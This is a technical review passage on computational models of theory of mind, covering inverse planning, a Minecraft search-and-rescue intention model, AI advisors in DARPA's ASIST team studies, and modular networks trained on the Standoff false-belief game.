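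### The cost of planning for every hypothesis

The method has to solve a planning problem for every set of desires it considers. Three trucks with seven reward levels each give 343 problems, but ten trucks would give more than 280 million. Each problem is also hard to solve, because the planner has to consider what the student might see later and how he would respond. As Baker acknowledges, finding the best plan under this kind of uncertainty is computationally intractable in general.

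*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives the complexity of exact goal inference as O(GBT), so the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals G, the planning budget B and the number of time steps T. With 343 goals, a budget of 1,000 units of search per step and 15 steps, exact inference takes about 5 million units. The total rises further if the observer also has to consider many possible beliefs.

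The usual reply is that the planner doesn't need to be exact. Baker and colleagues used approximate methods in both experiments, and they point out that modern solvers can handle problems with millions of states. They also suggest that an observer could reduce computation by alternating between belief and desire instead of considering every pair. In the first experiment, for example, the observer could start with no view about the student's beliefs, infer his desires from the whole path, and then use them to infer what he had believed. Other designs, such as the one in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), assume that the actor searches only part of the way before moving, so the observer doesn't have to compute complete plans in advance either. *MMToM-QA* (2024) identifies the actor's planner as the computational bottleneck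 and replaces it with a language model.

Approximation reduces the computation needed, but it isn't clear that full inverse planning still describes people's judgments well when the task gets harder. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) found that inverse planning matched human judgments less closely as tasks became more complex. A version with a bias related to how predictable a plan is matched them better, and complexity did not affect its fit.

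### Adding the relationship between two people

The food-truck experiments involve a single student. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to pairs of people. If Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito, an observer will probably think they are close friends or a couple. A model containing only food preferences and physical effort can't infer this.

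Their model treats the pair as a single planner and gives each joint action a utility:

U(a) = w₁ · d · g(a) − w₂ · effort(a) − w₃ · risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ

Here d is how much the pair want the outcome, g(a) is how fully the action achieves it, and the three w's are fitted weights. The last term is discomfort. Risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, for instance through saliva or private information, and I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 for entirely formal to 1 for entirely intimate. The exponent γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. If γ is 1 and biting the same burrito has a risk of 0.8, the discomfort before weighting is 0.72 for near-strangers (I = 0.1) and 0.08 for a close couple (I = 0.9).

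The grid in the food-truck experiments fixes the available actions and the effort each one takes, but a story about two people at lunch does not. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, therefore proposes other things the pair could have done, usually two to four, such as fetching a knife or walking away. In separate queries, it rates every action for goal satisfaction, effort and risk. A hand-specified probabilistic model, rather than the language model, then turns these utility ratings into action probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to infer what the story leaves out about the pair.

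Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States. Each participant gave a judgment before and after learning what a pair did, and the researchers compared the change with the model's prediction. When participants knew the relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence of desire in formal pairs, who must want the food more to put up with the discomfort. When they had to infer the relationship, they took biting the same burrito as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to get.

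The model's predictions correlated with people's average changes in judgment at 0.991 for the two experiments on desire and 0.987 for the two on relationships. In two further experiments on topics such as sharing a bed, lending a hairbrush or comparing salaries, the correlation was 0.988. The researchers estimated the highest correlation they could expect, 0.996 or 0.997 each time, by comparing one half of the participants with the other. Weights fitted only to the food stories still gave a correlation of 0.977 on the other topics, so the discomfort term isn't specific to food.

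Removing terms from the utility again shows what each contributes. Without the discomfort term, the model made almost the same inferences about desire for formal and intimate pairs and could infer nothing about their relationship. With only the discomfort term, it correctly linked risky actions to intimacy but did not account for hunger or missing knives as alternative explanations.

These correlations are for averages over 16 stories per condition, which smooths out errors on individual stories. After seeing where the original model went wrong, the researchers added a rule that gave more weight to some of the alternative actions when people judged intimacy or physical circumstances. They didn't check in this study whether the language model's alternatives matched the ones people think of. They prompted it to answer as a regular adult from the United States, so its judgments of what is awkward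 may not apply in places where people greet new acquaintances with a kiss or discuss their salaries freely.

The extension also lacks the food-truck model's variable for beliefs. Because it treats the pair as one planner, it can't represent a difference between them. If Bob shares the burrito only to avoid offending Alice, the model can't infer that he is uncomfortable and she isn't.

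## A search-and-rescue model that learns desires and hand-codes belief and planning

The food-truck model can only consider desires that its designers have listed, and every part of it is hand-coded. Oguntola and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict intentions from records of people's actions, and hand-coded only the belief module and the actor's planner. They tested the model on a search-and-rescue task in Minecraft, a video game with a world made of blocks.

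In this task, a participant searches a damaged building for injured victims to treat. The data are 75 trajectories from human participants in three conditions, which differed in what participants had learned about the task beforehand. Two people who have seen the same rooms may go different ways at the same junction because one knows something about the victims or the building that the other does not.

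### A belief grid that forgets

The belief module is a set of rules for maintaining a grid over the map, in which each cell holds the person's estimate of what is at that position. When a position comes into view, the rules update its cell with what the person sees there. While the position is out of view, the person's confidence in the estimate fades. Leonardo, by contrast, either keeps a record or deletes it.

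One simple formula for forgetting mixes the old belief about an unseen cell with an uninformed guess:

b(new)(x) = (1 − ε) · b(x) + ε · u

Here b(x) is the probability a person assigns to position x holding a particular thing, such as a victim, u is the probability they would assign if they had never seen the position, and ε is the rate of forgetting per step. Suppose a position can hold four things, so that u is 0.25, and ε is 0.01. Someone who has just seen a victim there assigns that a probability of 1. After 100 steps without another look, the original belief has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the probability has dropped to 0.52. If ε is 0.001, the probability is still 0.93.

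The designers have to choose the forgetting rate, and a single value makes everyone forget at the same speed. The trajectories don't record what people remembered, so a bad choice would show up only as wrong predictions about where people go.

### A* as the actor's planner

An intention in this model is a position on the map, such as that of a victim or a door. Given this position and the belief grid, the actor's planner has to work out the person's next action. Oguntola and colleagues use A* search (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. It gives each position n that it reaches a score:

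score(n) = c(n) + h(n)

The first term is the number of steps from the start to n, and the second is an estimate of the number still to go. A* always continues from the position with the lowest score. If the goal is five cells to the east, a step east scores 1 + 4 = 5 and a step west scores 1 + 6 = 7, so A* explores east first. When it meets a wall, it goes back to the lowest-scoring position it has not yet explored. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* finds a shortest route.

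The planner searches the map as the person believes it to be. If rubble has blocked a corridor and the person doesn't know, their grid still shows the corridor as open, and A* predicts that they will walk towards the rubble.

The desire module has to come before the A* planner, which makes it hard to train. Neural networks usually learn by gradients. The training program computes how the error in the output would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the desire module gives a victim on the left a probability of 0.60 and a door on the right 0.40. The planner takes the more probable position and predicts a left turn, but the person turns right. Lowering the victim's probability to 0.59 doesn't change the route, so it doesn't change the error. The prediction changes only when the door becomes more probable than the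 victim, and then it switches abruptly to a right turn. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the training program cannot use it to adjust the desire module.

Oguntola and colleagues kept A*, which does not pass gradients back, and had no record of people's intentions, so they needed another source of training labels. Later tests that swap modules instead replace A* with a neural network that does pass gradients back, and some later networks with supervised channels require the correct mental states during training.

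### Two stages of training

They obtained the labels by running the planner in advance and training a separate network, the inverse action module, on the results. In the first stage, the program picks an intention at random for a given belief grid, with nearer positions more likely:

π(z) = (1/d(z)) / Σ (1/d(z′))

d(z) is the distance to position z, and the sum runs over all the candidate positions. For a victim at distance 2 and a door at distance 4, the values 1/2 and 1/4 scale to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The program then runs A* towards the chosen position and records the action. Each run gives a triple of belief, intention and action, and the program can generate any number of triples without observing anyone's choices.

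The inverse action module learns from these triples to predict the intention from the belief and the action. Suppose the program draws 900 intentions in the situation above and picks the victim 600 times and the door 300 times. If the victim is to the left and the door to the right, every triple with a left turn has the victim as its intention, so the module learns to give the victim a probability of 1 after a left turn. If both are straight ahead in the same corridor, all 900 triples contain the same action, and the module learns to give the victim a probability of 2/3 and the door 1/3. With enough triples, its output approaches the result of Bayes' rule with π as the prior and A* as the planner. The searches all happen during training, so the trained module can interpret an action without planning.

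The second stage uses the human trajectories. At each step, the belief module reconstructs the person's belief. The inverse action module takes that belief and the person's action and returns a probability for each position. These probabilities serve as labels for the desire module, which receives only the belief as input and so learns to predict the intention before the person acts on it. A* can then predict the action.

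The labels also depend on the next location the person reached. A step down the corridor could lead to either the victim or the door, but if the person then reaches the door, that shows where they were going. This information is available for training because the whole trajectory has been recorded, but an observer watching live doesn't have it yet.

### The labelling as one step of expectation-maximisation

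If we set aside the realised location for now, the second stage has the form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model to partly hidden data, although Oguntola and colleagues do not present it that way. Expectation-maximisation uses the current model to compute probabilities for the hidden part, refits the model to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the model stops changing.

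The intention is the hidden part here. The first step uses Bayes' rule, with π as the prior, to compute P(z | a, b), and the inverse action module approximates the result. The second step chooses the desire module g to maximise

Σ P(z | a, b) · log g(z | b)

where the sum runs over every recorded step and every candidate intention. Training g on the labels with the usual loss for classification does exactly this. The procedure then stops after one round. A second round would put the trained desire module in place of π, recompute the labels and train again.

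Whether one round is enough depends on how clearly actions distinguish between intentions. Suppose the victim is at distance 2, the door is at distance 4 in the opposite direction, and people turn towards the victim 30% of the time. Each turn then reveals the person's goal, so the labels are all 0 or 1, and the desire module learns 0.30 for the victim and 0.70 for the door. The prior of 2/3 and 1/3 has no effect.

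If both goals are instead down the same corridor, every person takes the same action and the labels are always 2/3 and 1/3. The desire module learns those values whatever people want. Even if nobody in the data cared about the victim, it would still predict the victim as the goal two times out of three. Repeating the procedure on this situation alone would not change the result, because the actions contain no information about the goal.

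More rounds can help when the recorded steps include both kinds of situation. Suppose half the steps are at the junction and half in the corridor, and the desire module gives the victim the same probability in both. After one round it learns 0.48, the average of 0.30, which reflects what people want, and 0.67, which the designers assumed. In the second round, the corridor labels use 0.48 instead of 0.67, and the module learns 0.39. The third round gives 0.35, and the values continue towards 0.30.

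The realised location can correct this without more rounds. If the labels in the corridor depended only on the realised location, and 30% of people ended up at the victim, the module would learn 0.30 and 0.70 there too. If the realised location made up only a quarter of each label, the module would learn about 0.58 for the victim. But the realised location has its own errors. Someone heading for a victim in the next room reaches the door first, and someone who gives up on a victim because of unexpected rubble may end up somewhere they had not intended to go.

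There is also a way to train the desire module by gradients while keeping A*. Instead of passing on only the most probable intention, the program can run A* for every candidate and add up the probabilities of those that lead to the observed action:

P(a | b) = Σ P(a | b, z) · g(z | b)

In the example where the person turned right, this gives 0.40, the probability of the door. Raising the door's probability to 0.41 raises the result to 0.41, so the result has a gradient even though A* itself has none. This method requires a search for every candidate at every recorded step, which the inverse action module avoids.

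Both methods are unreliable when people don't move as A* prescribes. A* prescribes one action for each intention and gives every other action a probability of zero. If someone takes a step that A* prescribes for none of the candidate intentions, they all have zero likelihood and Bayes' rule gives an undefined result. The inverse action module still returns probabilities, but they depend on how the network happens to generalise from its training triples.

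This can happen even when the person takes a shortest route. On an open grid, 20 different shortest routes lead to a victim three cells north and three cells east. Half start with a step north and half with a step east. If A* always breaks the tie in favour of north, a person who steps east appears to be going somewhere else. The noisy-rational formula avoids both problems because it gives equally good first steps the same probability and worse ones a small probability. Oguntola and colleagues could have used it with the route lengths from A*.

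### Concept whitening

The desire module's output has a clear meaning, but its internal values do not. An ordinary network may spread information about the victims, the doors and the person's knowledge across many units, none of which corresponds to anything a person could name. Oguntola and colleagues used a technique called concept whitening to make some of the module's internal values correspond to ten concepts, which are labelled properties of the situation, such as whether there is a victim nearby.

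The technique has two parts. Whitening first shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and so that no two of them are correlated. If μ is the average of the original values v, and W is the matrix that removes the correlations, the whitened values are

y = W(v − μ)

The training program then rotates these values so that the examples of each concept lie as far as possible along an axis of their own. It looks for perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂ and so on that maximise

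Σ average of (qⱼ · y) over the examples of concept j

where the sum runs over the concepts. A rotation keeps the values uncorrelated, so the second step doesn't undo the first.

Suppose there are two concepts and two whitened values, and the examples of "victim nearby" average (0.6, 0.8) while those of "door nearby" average (0, 1). The best rotation gives each concept an average of 0.89 on its own axis and 0.45 on the other's. This overlap occurs because victims and doors tend to be near the person at the same moments, but the axes have to be perpendicular. A high value on the "victim nearby" axis suggests that the network has detected a victim, but a nearby door can also raise that value.

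Named axes make it easier to see what influenced a prediction. If the desire module predicts that a person wants to go to an empty room, a designer can check whether the victim axis was high at the time. The named beliefs and intentions that connect the modules also make the system more transparent, but the designers built those into its structure, whereas the concept axes are learned in training and may not match their names well.

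### Accuracy with and without named concepts

The concepts also changed how well the model predicted people's intentions.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No concept whitening | 73.0% |
| Concept whitening with all ten concepts | 84.0% |
| Concept whitening with transfer from an already trained network | 84.1% |
| Concept whitening with a reduced set of concepts | 69.2% |
| Concept whitening with another reduced set | 41.2% |

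With all ten concepts, the share of wrong predictions fell from 27% to 16%. Oguntola and colleagues conclude that interpretability can increase accuracy substantially "under the right conditions", although designers often expect it to reduce accuracy. But both reduced sets of concepts did worse than no concepts, and one of them lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. The whitening may cause some of this loss. It gives every direction in the layer the same variance, which amplifies directions that were mostly noise, and a badly chosen set of concepts may not make up for that.

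The gain is hard to attribute to interpretability because the version with concept whitening had more information to learn from. Its training included examples marked as having each property, while the plain network had to learn from the movements alone which properties mattered. A fairer comparison would give the plain network the same ten labels, for instance by training it to predict them alongside the intention. If that network also reached 84%, the labels would explain the gain, and the named axes would make the model easier to interpret without affecting its accuracy.

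The test set is also small, with only 15 of the 75 trajectories. Each trajectory provides many predictions, but they are not independent, since a person who searches in an unusual way is hard to predict throughout. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 15 people would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The drop to 41.2% is far too large to be explained by which people were in the test set, and the rise to 84.0% probably is too. The difference between 73.0% and 69.2% might not appear with other participants.

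Every version in the table has the same modular structure, so the results don't show whether that structure helps. Oguntola and colleagues did not compare the model with a network trained end-to-end to predict where people go, or with a Bayesian observer. A Bayesian observer using A* would have needed fairly little compute. With 30 candidate positions and four possible moves, computing the noisy-rational probabilities would take about 120 short searches per step. Comparing the model with this observer would have shown how much the learned desire module adds to a fixed prior.

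The accuracy figure also doesn't test the inferred beliefs. Oguntola and colleagues give discovering false beliefs as one reason to model mental states, but a model can correctly predict that someone will enter a room even if its inference about what they expect to find there is wrong. The model has no planner for an assistant, and it gave no advice in this study.

### From one player to advised teams

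The Minecraft task was part of *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* (ASIST), a larger programme that did go on to test advice. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran ASIST to give machines the basic social skills they need to work with human teams. *DARPA Project Aims To Use Machine Social Intelligence to Improve Teamwork* (Spice and Young, 2020) describes Carnegie Mellon's part, a four-year, $6.6 million project led by Katia Sycara, one of the three researchers behind the 2021 model. Her group planned to infer a single player's state of mind first, then those of several players at once. Other groups built their own agents for ASIST, including MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), which combined probabilistic models with symbolic systems to infer players' goals, beliefs and mental workload.

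*Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* describes a test in which agents had to infer which knowledge training a participant had received and which type of victim the participant would rescue next. The experimenters had assigned the training, so they could check the agents' inferences about a participant's knowledge against a known answer. This is a firmer standard than predicting the next location a person reaches. The experimenters also compared the agents with one another and with human observers. The test of belief is coarse, since the agents only had to identify a person's training and not what the person believed about each room.

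In the programme's third study, agents advised teams of three. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports on 113 teams that each carried out two 17-minute rescue missions in a partly collapsed building. A medic could diagnose and stabilise victims, an engineer could clear rubble, and a transporter could move quickly and detect victims from a distance. Critically injured victims needed the medic and a second person together. Fifteen teams had no advisor, 14 had a human advisor and 84 had one of six AI agents.

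The agents had access to each player's actions and field of view, but had no information about where the undiscovered victims were. Some used Bayesian methods to track several hypotheses about the players. Others estimated each player's knowledge on a two-dimensional map and made predictions with neural networks trained on annotated human data and simulated players. This approach was similar to the 2021 model's. The agents sent advice as text messages and were not allowed to do any rescue work.

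Bendell and colleagues sorted the teams by their members' skill at the task and aptitude for teamwork, and compared the 53 teams that were high on both (strong) or low on both (weak). The type of advisor had no significant effect on the mission score overall, but it interacted with the type of team. Weak teams did better with an AI advisor than with none, and gained about as much as they did from a human advisor. Strong teams gained nothing from the AI advisors and may have done worse with them. The size of the benefit to weak teams is uncertain, because only 15 teams in the whole study had no advisor, so at least one of the two groups without an advisor had seven teams or fewer. The study also didn't test any agent with its model of the players switched off, so it can't rule out that reminders on a fixed schedule would have helped weak teams just as much.

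*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the six agents, which tracked only properties of the team, such as coordination and motivation, and did not model what anyone believed about the building. The agent received measurements from other groups' software, updated its estimates by Bayesian theory of mind and chose the message with the highest predicted benefit to teamwork. The researchers drew the links between these variables by hand and admit to "significant guesswork". The 13 teams they report on had the worst mission scores of any group but the best score for collective effort, ahead even of the teams with human advisors. Those teams had also scored lower on game skills beforehand, and the agent intervened less often than any other.

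The agent's individual messages had mixed results. When it pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, 12 or more falls would happen by chance about 12% of the time. But a fall was more likely than a rise even without the message, because the agent sent it when the problem was at its worst. A similar reminder to help a player with many unanswered requests was followed by an improvement in only two of 20 trials.

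Pynadath and colleagues also mention that, across the whole study, teams with a human advisor did not score significantly better than teams with none. Since human advisors have theory of mind, the mission score may be a poor test of whether an artificial advisor has it. There may have been little that advice alone could improve, or the players may have been too busy to read it.

The content of the messages supports the second possibility. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages from all six agents by content and compared each team's mix with its score in the second mission. Encouragement made up 30% of all messages. In one trial, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. Teams tended to score lower when encouragement made up a larger share of the messages they received (correlation −0.24).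 Shared information, such as the location of a shortcut or of a victim ready to be moved, made up only 3% of messages, but teams that received a larger share of it tended to score higher (0.32). The same was true of status updates (0.25).

These correlations are modest and don't establish causation. Agents may have encouraged teams that were already struggling, and an agent that sent more information may have been better in other ways too. But the pattern is what one would expect if an advisor helps mainly by filling gaps in what people know. An agent needs a record of who has seen what, much like the belief grid, to tell one player about a shortcut that another has found, but it can send encouragement such as "Great job" without one.

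In the fourth study, teams of three searched for bombs and defused them by using coloured tools in the right order. Each player could carry only two of the three colours. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,095 missions in which teams had one of two AI advisors: ATLAS, from Carnegie Mellon, or RITA, from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs. They found no clear improvement over what one might expect of teams without an AI advisor. The teams that seemed to benefit were the strong ones, the opposite of the third study, and they benefited mainly from suggestions about dividing the work.

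The two advisors could reply only through pop-up messages with a fixed choice of answers, which may have interrupted players at bad moments. They also kept no memory between missions, although the 276 participants often came back, one of them for 131 missions. An advisor could therefore give an experienced player the same advice as a beginner, even though it could track what the player had seen in the last ten minutes.

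## Replacing hand-coded modules with neural networks one at a time

Oguntola and colleagues trained a desire module but kept their belief module and planner hand-coded, so they didn't test whether a network could learn those too. In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda started with a complete set of rules that plays a simple game perfectly. They then replaced its modules with neural networks, mostly one at a time, and measured how well the system still played.

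### A contest for hidden treats

The game, called Standoff, copies an experiment that psychologists first ran with chimpanzees. *Experimental design and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, in which two animals wait on opposite sides of a room while experimenters put out food. The animal under test is subordinate and gives way if both go for the same food. The experimenters control what the dominant animal knows by closing its door at chosen moments. A subordinate that takes account of this can go for food the dominant animal hasn't seen.

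An animal could also pass the test by learning a rule such as "avoid food that the other animal has looked at", without knowing what the other animal knows. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli therefore proposed a stricter version in three stages. The animal first finds food alone, then competes with a fully informed rival, and only then meets rivals with missing or false beliefs.

In Standoff, a large and a small treat go into two of five boxes and may then move. The player always sees these events, but a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. Both then choose a box, and the opponent wins if they choose the same one. The opponent follows fixed rules and goes where it last saw the large treat. If it never saw the large treat, it goes for the small one, and if it saw neither, it goes to box 2. It assumes that nothing changes while it can't see.

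In one trial, the small treat appears first, say in box 3, while the wall blocks the opponent's view. The wall then opens, and both agents see the large treat go into box 4. The wall closes again, and the large treat moves to box 1. The opponent now falsely believes the large treat is in box 4 and doesn't know that the small one exists. It goes to box 4, which is empty, so the player can take the large treat from box 1. A player that assumed the opponent knew where both treats were would avoid box 1 and take the small treat.

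The player can't always choose correctly just by knowing whether the opponent knows about the large treat. In one trial in *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024), the opponent sees only the small treat go into a box, and the two treats then swap places behind the wall. The opponent goes for the small treat and gets the large one by accident. The player's best choice is therefore the small treat, even though the opponent has never seen the large one.

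### One set of modules for each agent

In the terms used so far, the opponent is the actor and the player is the observer, although the player competes instead of helping. The system has no desire module, because every opponent wants the same thing. It has the following parts.

| Module | What it computes | Hand-coded rule | Network that can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat perception | Where each treat is visible at each of five time steps | Reads the treats' positions from the grid | Feedforward network |
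| Vision | Whether the agent can see at each step | Reads the cells that show the wall | One linear layer |
| Presence | Whether there is an opponent | Reads one cell at the first step | One linear layer |
| Belief | Which box the agent thinks each treat is in at the end, or that it never saw it | Favours the most recent sighting | Two layers |
| Decision | Which box the agent chooses | Takes the large treat if it is free, then the small one, then box 2 | Two layers |

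A feedforward network passes information straight from input to output and keeps no memory between steps. Every module except presence has one copy for the player and a mirrored copy for the opponent. The opponent's copies predict which box the opponent will choose, and the player's decision module takes this prediction and the player's own beliefs as inputs.

The belief rule is a smooth version of "believe what you last saw", the rule that Leonardo follows. Leaving out the "never saw it" option, one way to write it is

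b(x) ∝ Σ exp(2t) · v(t) · s(t, x)

Here s(t, x) is 1 if the treat is visible in box x at step t, v(t) is 1 if the agent can see at that step, and the sum runs over the five steps. Suppose the large treat appears in box 4 at step 2 and in box 1 at step 4. The player sees both, so box 1 gets a weight of exp(8) and box 4 gets exp(4), which puts 98% of the player's belief on box 1. The opponent can't see at step 4, so all its belief stays on box 4.

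### Training a network through fixed rules

The A* planner in the Minecraft model passes no gradients back, but Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda wrote all their rules as differentiable functions. A training program can therefore trace an error in the player's final choice back through the rules to a network anywhere in the chain.

For example, the player's decision rule has to work out whether the opponent will claim the large treat. It computes

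contested = Σ L(i) · C(i)

where L(i) is the player's belief that the large treat is in box i, C(i) is the predicted probability that the opponent chooses box i, and the sum runs over the boxes. In the false-belief trial, L(1) is close to 1. If an untrained vision module wrongly reports that the opponent saw the treat move, C(1) is also high, and the player leaves box 1 alone. The correct answer is box 1. The training program can raise the player's probability of choosing it by lowering C(1), and it can lower C(1) by changing what the vision module reports for the step when the treat moved.

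The functions have to be sharp to behave like rules, which makes training harder. For example, the sigmoid 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 0.5))) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a larger k makes the step sharper. With k = 90, an input of 0.4 gives an output of 0.0001 and a slope of only 0.01, so a small change to the input hardly changes the error. With k = 10, the slope at 0.4 is about 2, but a perfectly clear input of 1 gives 0.993 instead of 1. The researchers found that gentler functions made the perception modules easier to train but limited their accuracy, and they settled on k = 90.

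The final choice also provides little information about the intermediate values. In the false-belief trial, box 1 is the right answer as long as the opponent goes anywhere else, so a module that predicts box 5 gets the same credit as one that correctly predicts box 4. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, where a network working with fixed rules gives correct final answers from wrong intermediate values. Making the rules differentiable doesn't help, because softened rules usually keep the unintended solutions along with the intended one (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023).

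### Random output in one module at a time

The researchers sorted the trials into four sets:

- Solo has no opponent.
- Informed has an opponent that knows where both treats are.
- ToM-Simple has an opponent that never saw the large treat, or never saw either treat, and that sees no treat change places.
- ToM-Complex has every other state of belief, including all the false beliefs.

The hand-coded system chose correctly in every trial of all four sets. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the output of one module at a time with random output. Randomizing the player's own decision module reduced accuracy to 20%, the rate for guessing among five boxes. Randomizing treat perception or the player's belief module reduced accuracy about as much.

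The opponent's vision, belief and decision modules made no difference in Solo trials, which have no opponent to predict. In Informed trials, a presence module with random output failed to detect the opponent half the time, and the player chose correctly in about half the trials. In ToM-Complex, random output from the opponent's vision module hurt performance more than random output from any other part of the opponent model.

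Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda conclude that every component is necessary, but their experiment shows this only for their own design, in which later rules use every module's output. Their earlier work found that a network without such modules can also solve the whole game if it trains on every kind of trial.

### Which modules generalise

In the second experiment, a network replaced the random module and learned from limited experience. The first training set contained only Solo trials, and later sets added Informed, then ToM-Simple, then all remaining types. For each combination, the researchers trained 20 networks on 4,000 batches of 1,024 trials. They tested the three with the lowest error on held-out trials of the kinds in the training set.

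| Module replaced by a network | Result on kinds of trial missing from training |
|---|---|
| Player's treat perception | Near-perfect |
| Player's belief | 88% |
| Opponent's presence | Good once training includes Informed trials |
| Opponent's treat perception; opponent's belief | Good on ToM-Complex after training that includes ToM-Simple |
| Opponent's vision | 40–52% on ToM-Complex |

These percentages are the accuracy of the player's final choice when one module is a network and the rest are correct rules. With the opponent's vision module learned from the simpler sets, accuracy was 40–52%. Guessing among the five boxes would score 20%, and a player that knew where both treats were and picked one at random would score about 50%, because the best choice is always one of the two. The system therefore gained almost nothing from having correct rules in its other modules when this one was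 learned from the simpler sets.

The training sets help explain why. In Solo trials, the module's output affects nothing, so it receives no useful gradient. In Informed trials, the module can always output that the opponent sees everything without causing a mistake, so nothing in the data corrects this reasoning shortcut. ToM-Simple includes opponents who miss events, but none who see the large treat and then miss a later move. If the linear layer receives one number per step, it has 25 weights between input steps and output steps, and only the five that connect each step to itself should matter. Training on the simpler trials may leave the other 20 at values that work only on those trials.

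Training itself may also be a problem. When trained on all four sets, nearly every version passed 98%, but the module labelled "perception-op" never fully converged. If this is the opponent's vision module, as seems likely, then its score is poor partly because the network is hard to fit, even with the right examples.

The 88% for the player's own belief module is more surprising, because Solo trials contain the same patterns of movement as the harder ones. The researchers suggest that networks are hard to train in combination with differentiable rules. The result also complicates the contrast they draw between first-person modules, which mostly generalise well, and third-person modules, which mostly don't. The opponent's treat perception and belief modules did generalise once training included some uninformed opponents. The clearest gap is in vision, where the data did little to favour the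 right function.

### Using oneself as a model of the opponent

Simulation theory is one psychological account of how people might fill such a gap. It holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation and using their own thinking to predict what the other person will think. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces the theory to Robert Gordon in 1986. The main competing view is that children learn about minds from evidence.

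Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda based a test of parameter sharing on simulation theory. Parameter sharing means using the same network weights for the player's and the opponent's copies of a module. They compared three arrangements. In the split arrangement, each copy had its own weights. In the shared arrangement, both copies used the same weights, which learned from both. In the detached arrangement, both copies also used the same weights, but these learned only from the player's side.

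Sharing weights was expected to help, since a player that has learned to track treats for itself could apply the same skill to the opponent. For treat perception and belief, neither form of sharing generalised better than separate weights. Shared weights brought only marginal gains for the decision module and when all the modules were learned together. No arrangement generalised consistently well to ToM-Complex.

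The researchers had foreseen a possible obstacle. The opponent often misses events, but the player never does, so the player has no experience of how a belief forms from incomplete observations. In the detached arrangement, the belief module's five vision inputs always mean "can see", so the module can learn to ignore them and output the treat's latest position. In the false-belief trial, a module that had learned this would output box 1 for the opponent, who believes the treat is in box 4.

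To give the player first-hand experience of uncertainty, random steps were hidden from it during training. The chance of hiding a step rose from zero to 50% by halfway through training. The program did this five times per trial, which gave the player five beliefs that might conflict. An extra module combined them into one, giving more weight to the more certain beliefs. This noticeably improved shared treat perception but did not consistently help the other modules, and it sometimes stopped the networks from fitting even their training data. A lack of first-hand uncertainty is therefore at best part of the explanation.

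Hiding steps may also have made the two agents less alike. A treat may have moved during a step the player missed, so the hand-coded belief rule for these trials sets the player's uncertainty to 0.3. The opponent's uncertainty is set to 0 because the opponent always assumes that nothing has changed. A shared belief module has to produce both kinds of belief, although its designers introduced sharing on the assumption that the two agents think alike. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025), a one-page abstract with no accuracy figures, also lists swapping roles with the opponent as a way to expose the player to uncertainty. Swapping would let the player miss events under the opponent's conditions.

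Animal experiments suggest that experience of blocked vision helps individuals judge what others can see only if they can apply that experience to someone else. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which some 18-month-old infants wore a trick blindfold that looked opaque but let them see. These infants later followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who had worn an ordinary blindfold. Lonardo and colleagues gave pet dogs a similar test with a transparent and an opaque screen, each inside a tunnel. The dogs remembered which screen was which but did not use this to judge what a person could see through them.

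Projection can also produce wrong answers. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents read identical transcripts and inferred what a partner wanted, while the experimenters changed only the agents' own private payoffs. The top priority that the agents reported for the partner still shifted by 15 percentage points. When an agent's payoffs matched the partner's, projection gave the right answer without any inference. One way to allow for differences is to copy the structure of the self-model but not its settings, as *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) does with separate models of self and other.

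### End-to-end networks on the same game

Earlier attempts at Standoff had no separate modules. In *Theory of Mind*, Michelson (2023) reported that standard reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, managed a preliminary navigation task but that none performed consistently on the tasks that test theory of mind.

The 2024 study trained a convolutional LSTM with supervised learning, using the correct box as the label for each trial. This type of network detects patterns in the grid and carries information from one step to the next. The researchers generated 47,040 different trials and sorted them by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. This gives nine combinations, each with the opponent either present or absent.

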